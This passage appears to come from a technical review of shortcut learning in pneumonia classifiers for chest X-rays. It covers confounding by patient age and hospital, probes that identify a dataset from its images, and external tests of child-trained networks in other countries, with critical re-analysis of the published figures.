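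The same network also failed on the group that Maleki and colleagues did not test, detecting pneumonia in only 1 of 158 adults who had it. In the reverse mixture, where all the sick patients were adults, the network classified every child as healthy and every adult as sick.

As confounding increased, internal scores tended to rise while scores on the balanced test set fell. The three architectures gave almost identical results, although SqueezeNet is far smaller than the other two. This is good evidence that the data cause the problem, but only for convolutional networks, since all three are of that kind.

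One recall is printed as 1.0000 ± 0.0056, which cannot be an average with its standard deviation, because no recall exceeds 1 and an average of exactly 1 leaves no room for variation. Each recall also corresponds to a whole number of images out of 158 or 159, as it would for a single run or the median of five. All five runs used the same test images, so the printed spreads leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few. For a recall of 75% on 158 images, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points.

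### Why a few exceptions helped the children and not the adults

Including fewer than 60 healthy children in training raised the share of healthy children correctly classified as healthy from 3.8% to 85.5%. Each group had about 1,426 images left after the team set aside the test images, so the 95% mixture can have held no more than about 70 healthy children, and not all of them were used for training. The mixture held a similar number of adults with pneumonia, but the share of them detected rose only from 0.6% to 1.3%.

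Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues conjecture that the children's dataset is more homogeneous and coherent, so a network is less likely to learn the confounder as a strong feature. They recommend further study. Pneumonia was much easier to recognise in the children than in the adults, which is a simpler explanation.

In the 95% mixture with mainly sick children, sick children outnumber healthy ones by about 20 to 1, and adults without pneumonia outnumber adults with it by the same ratio. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that minimises its loss should call an adult sick only if the signs in the lungs are more than 20 times as common in adults with pneumonia as in adults without it. Few adult images contain evidence that strong when the AUC for adults is 0.770, but with an AUC of 0.989 for children, most images of healthy children contain enough evidence to outweigh the 20-to-1 odds that a child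 is sick.

A rough calculation shows how well the 20-to-1 odds explain these results. It assumes that the scores of patients with and without pneumonia form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the balanced network's AUC. A classifier that applied the odds correctly would then detect about 1% of the sick adults and label about 76% of the healthy children as healthy. The measured figures are 1.3% and 85.5%. For the reverse mixture, the calculation gives 1% of healthy adults labeled as healthy and 76% of sick children detected, and the measured figures are 1.9% and 59.5%. The calculation fits the adults well and the children loosely, but it clearly reproduces the contrast between the two groups without any assumption about how coherent the datasets are.

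At 85% confounding, with the sick mainly children, the share of sick adults detected fell from 75.3% to 3.8%, but the AUC among adults fell only from 0.770 to 0.732. The network still separated sick from healthy adults nearly as well as before. However, it had learned that adults are seldom sick, so few sick adults scored above the threshold. A separate threshold for adults would have recovered most of the missed cases.

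At 95%, the AUC among adults falls further, to about 0.69, so the network had also learned less about pneumonia in adults. The design cannot show whether the shortcut caused this drop, because a mixture with stronger confounding also has fewer images of the rarer kind. A network trained only on adults, with fewer than 60 pneumonia cases among them, would probably do worse too.

The low AUC for adults, even after balanced training, probably has to do with the comparison group. Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the effects of model initialization on deep model generalization*, count 26,684 images in the RSNA dataset, of which 8,851 are normal and 6,012 have opacities that suggest pneumonia. That leaves 20,672 images without such opacities, exactly the number that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues give for their adult controls. If so, about 57% of these "controls" have some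 other abnormality, and the network had to tell pneumonia from other lung disease as well as from healthy lungs. (The team lists 2,614 adults with pneumonia, fewer than half of the 6,012, and does not explain the difference.)

Telling pneumonia from normal lungs is much easier in the same dataset. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, a network trained only on normal images and images with pneumonia-like opacities reached an AUC of 0.980. Its training set also had far more adult images, 11,652 in all.

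### The ranking that survives total confounding

Under total confounding, the networks put practically every child on the same side of the threshold, but they still gave the sick child the higher score in roughly four out of five pairs of one sick and one healthy child. Their AUC among children was 0.765 when all the sick patients in training were children and 0.812 when they were all adults. A network that responded only to the source would give all children about the same score and have an AUC of 0.5 among them, so these networks were also responding to something else.

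The AUC was well above 0.5 in both versions, so the networks must have used something that goes with sickness in both datasets. A resemblance between the healthy children and the adult images cannot be the whole explanation, because it would raise the AUC in one version and lower it in the other. Suppose the healthy children in Guangzhou were a little older than the sick ones, and so looked a little more like adults. A network that had learned "child means sick" would give them slightly lower scores and rank the pairs correctly by accident, but a network that had learned "adult means sick" would give them slightly higher scores, and its AUC would drop below 0.5. The same would happen with any other trait that made healthy children resemble the adult images, such as framing or exposure.

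White patches in the lungs are the most obvious possible explanation. They help separate sick children from healthy adults, and healthy children from sick adults, so training would have strengthened the filters that respond to them, even though the source alone was enough to separate the classes. Other features could have had the same effect. Very sick patients of any age may be harder to position and may breathe in less deeply, and some have tubes or wires on the chest. An AUC doesn't show whether a model relied on these features or on the white patches.

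The two versions also differ in reliability. When all the sick patients were adults, the AUC among children barely changed between runs, with a spread of 0.003. When all the sick patients were children, the spread was 0.138, so some runs must have ranked the children much less accurately than other runs did. The adult controls may explain this too. If more than half of the adults without pneumonia had abnormal lungs, white patches were a poor guide to the label in that version, and a network was less likely to learn to use them.

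An AUC of about 0.8 among children is not much worse than that of a network trained carefully on adults. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, trained a network on 46,947 adult X-rays selected to reduce bias. It had an AUC of 0.95 on adults and 0.82 on the full Guangzhou dataset. The comparison is loose, because Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues tested on only 317 children, but it suggests that a network trained on totally confounded data can detect pneumonia in children about as well as one trained only on adults.

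In principle, a developer could use that knowledge by choosing a new threshold for children. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC between 0.77 and 0.81 would allow a sensitivity and specificity of a little over 70% each. But choosing the threshold takes labelled images of both sick and healthy children from one source, and a developer who had those would do better to train on them. The balanced network correctly classified 96.9% of healthy children and 88.0% of sick ones.

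### Age, hospital or unfamiliar anatomy

In both experiments, the Guangzhou images differ from the RSNA images in patient age, country, hospital, equipment and processing. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues treat age as the confounder for simplicity, but acknowledge that the scanner, imaging protocol and preprocessing may also contribute. Maleki and colleagues attribute their result to anatomy and body position, based on a heatmap. Neither experiment can show whether the network learned to recognise children or some other feature of the Guangzhou images.

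The images also do not divide quite cleanly into children and adults. *Batch x-ray*, the catalogue entry for the mixed dataset of Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), gives no patient ages. The RSNA images come from the NIH collection, in which Rajaraman and colleagues count 5,257 images of patients under 18, most of them 11 or older. That is nearly 5% of the collection, whereas Muringathuparambil and colleagues put the share under 1%. If nearly 5% of the normal RSNA images also show minors, about 400 of the "adults" were under 18, mostly teenagers. In training, the hospital would then have predicted the diagnosis perfectly, and age would have predicted it almost perfectly.

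The NIH children would also make a good test to distinguish the two explanations. Rajaraman and colleagues count 3,066 images of them with normal lungs, 1,059 of which are from children between two and ten years old. If the network of Maleki and colleagues classified these healthy American children as sick, it would be responding to their age, and if it classified them as healthy, to something about the Guangzhou images. Neither team ran this test.

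A third possibility is that a network misreads small chests when it has never seen a healthy one. A classifier trained on both sick and healthy adults has also seen no healthy children, but its training data don't link childhood with disease, so its errors give an idea of how much this matters. Morton reports that a team led by George Morcos at the University of Maryland ran such a classifier, trained mainly on adults, on the whole Guangzhou dataset. According to Radiology Business' *AI trained on adult data set performs adequately*, it reported pneumonia in 512 of 1,583 healthy children (32%) and missed it in 862 of 4,273 sick ones (20%). The Maryland team attributed the false positives to anatomy and to the fact that small children often don't hold a deep breath, so many of the images show them breathing out.

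Flagging about a third of healthy children is a poor result, and it shows that unfamiliar anatomy causes errors. But the network of Maleki and colleagues flagged 96%, even though its training images included children's chests. The two classifiers differ in their training images and thresholds, so the gap of 64 percentage points does not precisely measure what confounding added. Still, the gap is too large to come from anatomy alone. The balanced network of Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, which was trained on images that included healthy children and flagged only 3%, supports the same conclusion.

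## What networks can tell from an X-ray besides disease

The experiments with children and adults could not show which of the many differences between the two groups of images the networks had picked up. Other researchers have studied such differences separately by training a network to predict something other than disease, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, and counting how often it is right on new images. This kind of test, called a probe, shows which cues in an X-ray a network could use.

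The 2018 study by Zech and colleagues set the pattern for this work by combining a probe with tests at other hospitals and an experiment that varied how strongly hospital correlated with pneumonia.

### Five comparisons between hospitals

The team collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. The average patient age was 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana.

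The labelling method differed by hospital. In Indiana, curators had read the radiologists' reports and labelled the images by hand. For the NIH images, software had applied hand-written rules to the reports. Mount Sinai had no labels, so the team labelled 405 reports and trained a program on them to label the rest. That program marked an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which probably accounts for part of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Indiana's rate was 1.0%, close to the NIH's.

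The team trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai, and both combined. They used 70% of the patients at these two hospitals for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all the Indiana pneumonia cases for external tests. This allowed five comparisons between internal and external test results. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if it were due to chance alone.

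| Trained on | Internal AUC | External test | External AUC (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | < 0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | 0.58 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | < 0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) | 0.001 |

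The external score was clearly lower in three of the five comparisons. The other two are inconclusive because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. Its confidence intervals are so wide that a drop as large as the one between the NIH and Mount Sinai could easily go unnoticed.

The network in the last row ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked them anywhere, although its AUC fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 there. That 0.815 is the highest AUC that any of the three networks reached in Indiana, and it is higher than the same network's AUC within either of its own hospitals. The hospital cue, which alone gave an AUC of 0.861, had inflated the internal score.

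The score of 0.931 was still a poor guide to how the network would perform in Indiana. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that the network caught about 95% of the pneumonia cases. Specificity was then 70.6% on the mixed test set but 23.0% in Indiana. The network flagged about 2,900 of the 3,807 Indiana images, and 1.3% of the flagged images had pneumonia, hardly more than the 1.0% among all the Indiana images.

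The mixed test set raised the AUC even for networks trained at one hospital. The Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH, but 0.862 on the two sets together. It was trained only on Mount Sinai images, so it cannot have learned that they show pneumonia more often than images from the NIH. It must have given them higher scores for some other reason, perhaps because the patients there really were sicker. A pooled AUC above the AUC at each hospital therefore shows that scores differ between hospitals, but does not prove that the network learned to recognise the hospitals.

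### How easily a network recognises the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). The researchers also examined the main directions of variation in the features a network extracts from each image, and found that hospital accounted for more of that variation than pneumonia did.

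They located this information in the image using the network's last convolutional layer, which divides an X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid of regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions (range 21 to 49) were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most. Technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals.

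Blacking out the token would therefore not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues suggest that the network relied on small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. These differences are somewhat less widespread than the count of 35.7 suggests, because in a network this deep each grid position also receives information from well outside its own square. A small piece cut from an X-ray might therefore not be enough to identify the hospital.

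The inverted grey scale that identified images from Mount Sinai's emergency department was a much cruder cue. Those images also had their own style of text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable machine. A second probe separated them from the ward images without error on 6,254 test images, which is unsurprising given these differences.

### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

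The probes show that a network can recognise the hospital. To find out whether a pneumonia classifier uses that information, Zech and colleagues drew five new sets of patients from their data. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and the same rate among men and women. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana images.

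| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Internal AUC | Calculated internal AUC | AUC in Indiana (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.87 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.83 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | – | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.83 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.87 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

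The calculated column gives the AUC of a hypothetical network that always recognises the hospital and otherwise detects pneumonia exactly as well as the balanced network, assuming that the test patients had the same pneumonia rates as the training patients. In the top row, 990 of the 1,000 sick patients come from Mount Sinai. Among random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, 52% have the sick patient from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, and the network ranks these correctly by hospital alone. In another 47%, both patients come from the same hospital, and the network ranks 73.9% of these pairs correctly, as the balanced network does. It ranks the remaining pairs, about one in 200, in the wrong order because of the hospital. The AUC is therefore 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.739, or 0.87. The rows with rates of 9% and 1% also require assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

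The measured values lie on either side of the calculated ones, and their averages (0.874 for the extreme sets and 0.834 for the milder ones) almost match them. The rise in internal AUC is therefore about what we would expect if the networks had added knowledge of the hospital to the same modest skill at detecting pneumonia. The hospital was equally easy to recognise in all five sets, but the internal score rose only when knowing the hospital helped to predict the label. This is the closest that any result on real X-rays comes to showing that a pneumonia classifier uses an image's source as a cue.

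The figures for Indiana are less certain. All four networks trained on unequal rates did worse there than the balanced network, which fits the idea that they learned less about pneumonia. But the intervals overlap widely, and all five scores are based on the same 39 cases. Zech and colleagues' P values compare each network's internal score with its external score, so they do not test whether the Indiana scores differ from one another.

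The design also changes more than the pneumonia rates. In the top row, nearly all the pneumonia cases the network learned from came from Mount Sinai, where labels were generous and many images were taken at the bedside. The network trained on the full, naturally mixed data had the best Indiana score, 0.815, although pneumonia was 28 times as common at one of its hospitals as at the other. It also had several times as many training images, which may have made up for any harm from that imbalance. The evidence that a link between hospital and disease inflates internal scores is strong, but this study's evidence that the link makes a classifier worse at other hospitals is only suggestive.

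Zech and colleagues list further limits. They did not plan their analysis in advance, and they knew too little about the patients to tell which differences made the hospitals recognisable. Their labels describe what radiologists wrote about an image. Doctors also use symptoms to diagnose pneumonia, and the networks had no information about them.

### Age, sex and body mass

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks could identify patient characteristics from X-rays. They used images from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one large hospital, and from two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 to answer a yes-or-no question about each characteristic. For age, the question was whether the patient was at least 63, or at least 60 in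 MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the AUCs.

| Characteristic | Respiratory failure patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| Medicaid insurance | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

The paper's summary gives the AUC for age as above 0.90, which is true of the two large collections but leaves out the 0.72 for patients with respiratory failure. Age may have been harder to learn from their images because fewer than 1,000 of these patients were available for training and their lungs were all badly affected.

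Some of the weaker results may come from other patient characteristics. Jabbour and colleagues predicted insurance from the patient's age alone with an AUC of 0.70, the same as the network's, so the network may only have estimated age.

A low AUC for predicting a trait does not show that the X-ray lacks information about it. Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race, in a small group of patients of whom 9% were Black. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 for race within groups of patients of similar body mass. Body mass alone gave an AUC of only 0.55 in that study, so it cannot explain the networks' results.

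These probes require a much harder distinction than the one between the Guangzhou children and American adults in the other networks' training data. To separate people over 60 from people under 60, a network has to find small changes in bone and soft tissue. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a network trained to estimate age directly, with an average error of 6.4 years. A network with errors of that size would seldom mistake a three-year-old for an adult.

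Jabbour and colleagues checked whether diagnostic networks would use such characteristics. They selected training images so that a characteristic always matched the diagnosis, then tested on patients in whom the two were unrelated. When the characteristic was sex, the AUC for pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR was 0.53, compared with 0.78 for a network trained on images without the link. In CheXpert it was 0.63 instead of 0.82. For heart failure in the patients with respiratory failure, it was 0.66 instead of 0.81. Six of the seven characteristics lowered the scores, and the exception was the pacemaker, which few patients had.

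Selecting images by sex or age also changes which patients a network learns from. To avoid this, the team kept the same training images and added an artificial cue. They blurred the images slightly, using one of two strengths, and made the strength depend on the diagnosis. They prepared three versions, in which a probe could tell the two strengths apart with an AUC of 0.73, 0.85 or 0.98. The diagnosis of heart failure clearly suffered in the two versions where the blur was easier to detect, but not in the hardest one. This agrees with the finding of Hermann and colleagues, in artificial data, that networks favour cues that are easy to extract. (Jabbour and colleagues also proposed a way of training that weakens the effect.)

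The probe's score is useful to developers even though it does not measure whether a pneumonia classifier uses the cue. A cue that a dedicated network can barely detect is less likely to distort the classifier than one it detects every time.

### Contrast and sharpness

Developers can crop out or black out a side marker, but they cannot remove an image's contrast or sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing and affect the lungs as much as the margins. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) built a tool to find such differences between a dataset's images of sick and healthy patients.

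Researchers randomly split 46,894 X-rays without findings from MIMIC-CXR into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because both halves held the same mix of people, machines and markers, the network could only use the altered contrast to distinguish them. The researchers trained a second kind of network in the same way, altering sharpness instead of contrast. They called these networks "shortcut detectives".

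The team checked each detective network in two ways on images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months. On the original images, the networks should have found no difference between the groups, and the AUCs for five architectures were between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. When the team altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, the networks separated the groups perfectly. COVID-19 itself whitens parts of the lungs, and if the networks had been detecting that, their AUCs on the original images would have been well away from 0.5.

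Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to other COVID-19 collections. In three collections that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. In COVIDx, a public collection popular with computer scientists, the AUCs were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast.

A network trained to detect COVID-19 on the COVIDx images had an internal AUC of 1.00 but AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on the Henry Ford images had an internal AUC of only 0.78 but AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 on the other collections. So within COVIDx, sharpness alone separated sick from healthy images better than the Henry Ford network did using all the signs of disease.

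Sharpness and contrast may not explain the COVIDx network's failure. An AUC of 0.84 is well short of 1.00, so the network probably used other differences as well, and comparing two training sets cannot separate these. But the detectives do show that differences of this kind exist in a widely used dataset, before anyone trains a classifier on it. The method needs no record of which machine took which image, so it could be applied to the Guangzhou dataset, which has no such record and which Zhang and colleagues did not include. Someone would first have to check that detectives trained on adults work on small children.

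### Naming the dataset

In 2011, computer-vision researchers proposed a test called "Name That Dataset!", in which they trained a program to identify which collection a photograph came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, repeated the test with four large collections of chest X-rays: the NIH's, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the Spanish collection PadChest.

To remove the obvious clues to each image's source, they first drew 100,000 frontal images from each collection, saved them in one file format with the same compression, resized them to the same dimensions, and rescaled each image's grey values to the same average and spread. No patient appeared in both training and test images. They then removed more and more of each image and trained AlexNet (an early convolutional network), ResNet-50, and a vision transformer (which works on image patches instead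 of small filters) on what remained. Random guessing would be right for 25% of the images. The table shows average F1 scores in per cent.

| What remained of the image | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the lungs, upper corners blacked out | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| Lungs, heart and large vessels only | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Flat shapes of the organs, without any texture | 85.5 | 86.6 | 68.4 |
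| Thin outlines of the organs | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

Cropping the images and blacking out parts of them made almost no difference, even with larger black patches. ResNet-50 still scored 93.7% when Dack and Dai shrank the cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which a faint pneumonia would be hard to find. They also tried to make the collections harder to tell apart by randomly changing intensity and texture during training and by blending images, but together these measures lowered the score only to 96.0%.

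Two further experiments, again with ResNet-50 and the cropped images, suggest which image features carry the information. When Dack and Dai cut each image into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the fine texture, the network scored 97.8%. When they shuffled all the individual pixels, which leaves only the distribution of grey values, it scored 62.5%. Texture must therefore account for most of the performance, though the distribution of grey values alone still gives a score far above chance, even after the rescaling.

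Dack and Dai conclude that intensity and texture drive the differences between collections, which fits their results. Their claim that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant goes too far, because a network given only outlines, which contain no texture, identified the source collection more than three times as often as guessing would. The network may have used lung size, since each lung filled 16 to 17% of the image in PadChest but only 12 to 14% in CheXpert. That difference could reflect framing, body size or how deeply the patients had breathed in.

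Some of these differences are visible without a neural network. For *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) averaged 10,000 images from each of the same four collections. The PadChest average had an artefact in the top left corner, and the distributions of grey values differed between every pair of collections except CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

Projection might have explained part of the result, since hospitals differ in how many bedside AP images they take. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, ruled this out by using only PA images from the four collections. Their network still had an F1 score of 0.993, and its weakest result was recognising 89.7% of the CheXpert images. They left text markers in place, which made their test easier than Dack and Dai's in that respect. Neither study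 matched the collections for disease, so some of the cues may come from the patients, who were often very ill in MIMIC-CXR.

### Why a readable cue may go unused

Rafferty and Rajan report the near-perfect score for identifying the dataset, and they also found that disease networks did much worse when tested on a different dataset from the same group. For example, a network trained on NIH images had an average AUC of 0.921 on new NIH images and 0.516 on CheXpert. Rafferty and Rajan suggest that the networks may have exploited the signatures of the datasets.

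Each disease network was trained on a single collection, so the dataset's identity cannot have been the shortcut. A cue within that collection or inaccurate labels may have contributed. When two radiologists each checked 20 images labelled as pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and 20 in CheXpert, they agreed with the label in only 15 to 45% of cases.

The results of Pooch and colleagues also show that the ease of telling two collections apart is a poor predictor of how well a classifier trained on one will work on the other. Their network trained on MIMIC-CXR detected pneumonia in NIH images with an AUC of 0.766, slightly better than the network trained on NIH images (0.757), and it also did slightly better on PadChest than PadChest's own network. But the NIH network's AUC for pneumonia fell to 0.597 on CheXpert. Networks can tell all of these collections apart almost perfectly, yet the loss in AUC ranges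 from nothing to 0.16.

Researchers often look at the features that a disease network computes just before its final answer. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that these features contain information about age, sex and race for several diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning*, a simple add-on could estimate age from the features of networks trained for three chest findings, with an average error of 11 to 12 years. Always guessing the average age gives an error of 13.6 years, so the features carried some information about age, but far less than a network trained to estimate age can get from the image. This need not be a shortcut, since hearts and lungs change with age and a network that measures them properly will pick up some information about age. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest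 X-ray disease detection models*, acknowledged that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information it encodes.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure directly how much classifiers depend on patient characteristics such as sex. They passed 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images through six large pretrained networks and trained simple classifiers for ten findings, including pneumonia, on the numbers each network produced for each image. They then subtracted the part of these numbers that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic and trained the classifiers again. They used the drop in AUC as their measure of dependence.

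| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the image | Average drop in AUC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 characteristics to read but among the least useful. Heart failure was harder to read and mattered most. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these drops, and how easily a network could read it explained very little more. Race and age were about equally associated with the findings on average, yet removing age caused a drop of 0.012, eight times the drop from removing race. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to race being linked with only a few findings, mostly through other illnesses.

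The method removes only what a linear formula can capture, and a small nonlinear network could still predict sex from the remaining numbers with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues also kept the pretrained networks frozen, whereas developers of a pneumonia classifier usually adjust all the layers, as Zech and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues therefore claim only to have measured linear use.

Kim and colleagues found that sex hardly affected classifiers in the ordinary MIMIC-CXR data, where sex and disease are only weakly linked. When Jabbour and colleagues made sex coincide with pneumonia in training images from the same collection, the AUC for pneumonia fell almost to chance. Sex was equally visible in both cases, so its link with the diagnosis explains the different results.

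### Two machines at one hospital

Most of these studies compare hospitals or whole collections, but the same reasoning applies to machines within one hospital, as in the Guangzhou dataset. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied PadChest, a set of X-rays from one hospital in Alicante, taken on machines from two manufacturers, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. They trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on X-rays and radiology reports, to detect an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung.

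An enlarged heart was about equally common in test images from Philips machines (8.9%) and from the others (8.3%). The overall AUC was 0.905, between the values for the two machine types taken separately (0.893 and 0.917), as one would expect if knowing the machine type did not help.

Of the 82 test images that showed a collapsed lung, 78 came from Philips machines, although each of the two manufacturers supplied about half of all the images. A score based only on the manufacturer would have an AUC of 0.73. The classifier's overall AUC was 0.875, higher than its AUC on either the Philips images (0.801) or the others (0.852). For these three figures to be consistent, the classifier must have correctly ranked at least about 94% of the pairs in which the patient with a collapsed lung was imaged on a Philips machine and the patient without one on the other make, compared with 80% of the pairs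 in which both were imaged on Philips machines.

A shortcut based on the machine would produce this pattern, and the enlarged heart serves as a natural control because the hospital, machines and pretrained network were the same. However, the numbers are small, and only four of the sick patients were imaged on Imaging Dynamics machines. The patients imaged on Philips machines may also have been sicker in ways that the classifier could legitimately detect, as may have happened with Mount Sinai's images.

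Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths of the network and recorded how confident each one was. Earlier work with artificial cues had found that noise spread over the whole image raises confidence in the early layers, while a small object in one place raises it in later layers. For collapsed lung in PadChest, confidence jumped in the early layers, which would fit a difference in image noise between the machines. But the Imaging Dynamics images also have a letter R in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the confidence curves which of the two the network had responded to.

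## Tests of child-trained classifiers on children from other hospitals

Probes and deliberately confounded training sets show how a pneumonia classifier can fail, but researchers have to test a child-trained classifier on children from another hospital to learn how well it works there. Few have done so. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* describes external testing of chest X-ray programs for children as still limited, even though many teams work on pneumonia.

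### From Guangzhou to the NIH

Xin and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on the 5,232 images in the Guangzhou training folder. They tested it on the 624 images in the Guangzhou test folder and on 383 NIH images of American children in the same age range, one to five. The AUC was 0.95 on the Guangzhou test images and 0.54, barely better than chance, on the NIH images. Sensitivity and specificity were 87% and 90% on the Guangzhou images, but 100% and 0% on the NIH images because the network classified every one as pneumonia.

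The paper presents both pairs of figures as results at the optimal threshold, the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This cannot be right for the NIH images. An AUC of 0.54 implies that some threshold gives a sum of at least 104%, but the reported sum is exactly 100%, which a program gets by always giving the same answer. Most likely, the team chose the threshold on the Guangzhou images and kept it. In that case, the network gave all the American children scores above the Guangzhou threshold, and it ranked the sick children hardly any higher than the healthy ones.

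The paper's 95% interval for the AUC, 0.51 to 0.57, is also too narrow. The usual formula, applied to 107 sick and 276 healthy children, gives about 0.47 to 0.61. Even so, the drop from 0.95 is far too large to be chance.

The NIH labels are an obvious possible source of error. Xin and colleagues counted an image as pneumonia if its software-generated NIH label was "pneumonia", "infiltration" or "consolidation". That gave 107 positive images, 28% of the 383 (the paper prints 25%). "Infiltration" is a loose term that radiologists use for many kinds of haze. Including it was defensible because the Guangzhou pneumonia images include viral cases that show only such haze, but it probably led to some children without pneumonia being counted as positive.

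How much could bad labels explain? Suppose that a share p of the children with a pneumonia label really have pneumonia, and a share q of the children with a normal label do too. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the network's scores, then

measured AUC = ½ + (p − q) × (true AUC − ½)

If the network had kept its true AUC of 0.95, a measured 0.54 would require p − q, the share of positive labels that were right minus the share of "normal" children who had pneumonia, to be 0.09. The labels would then be almost uninformative, so label errors cannot be the whole explanation. If the true AUC had instead fallen to about 0.77, roughly what a Guangzhou-trained network later reached in two other countries, p − q would be 0.15, or 0.39 at the upper end of the wider interval. A gap of 0.39 would arise if half the positive labels were right and 11% of the "normal" children had pneumonia.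 Labels that poor are believable, given how badly Cohen and colleagues found they agreed with later readings.

Researchers can reduce this doubt by using labels made to one written standard throughout. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*. They pretrained a network on adult images, fine-tuned it on 4,172 children's X-rays from the PERCH study, and tested it on two sets of children's images released by the World Health Organization.

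Xin and colleagues favour a different explanation, the wider field of view of the NIH images. The heatmaps for these images highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the skull and abdomen. Bone and abdominal organs are pale on an X-ray, so the network may have mistaken them for the white patches of pneumonia. This would explain why every score was high. It could also explain some of the loss of ranking accuracy, because the amount of skull in the image varies between children for reasons unrelated to pneumonia. The team calls this speculation and suggests testing it in future by cropping out those regions.

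They also tested only one architecture, but this is a minor limitation because the networks' performance in the next study fell by similar amounts with and without several design changes.

### Bangladesh and Vietnam

*Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries* (Nazim-E-Alam, 2026) reports a larger test with better-documented thresholds. Removing exact duplicates left 5,824 Guangzhou images for training and internal testing. The classifier averaged three copies of DenseNet-121, each trained from a different random starting point, and processed every X-ray twice, once whole and once with the lungs emphasized. Nazim-E-Alam then froze the classifier and applied it to 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh and 1,077 from the Vietnamese dataset of Pham and colleagues.

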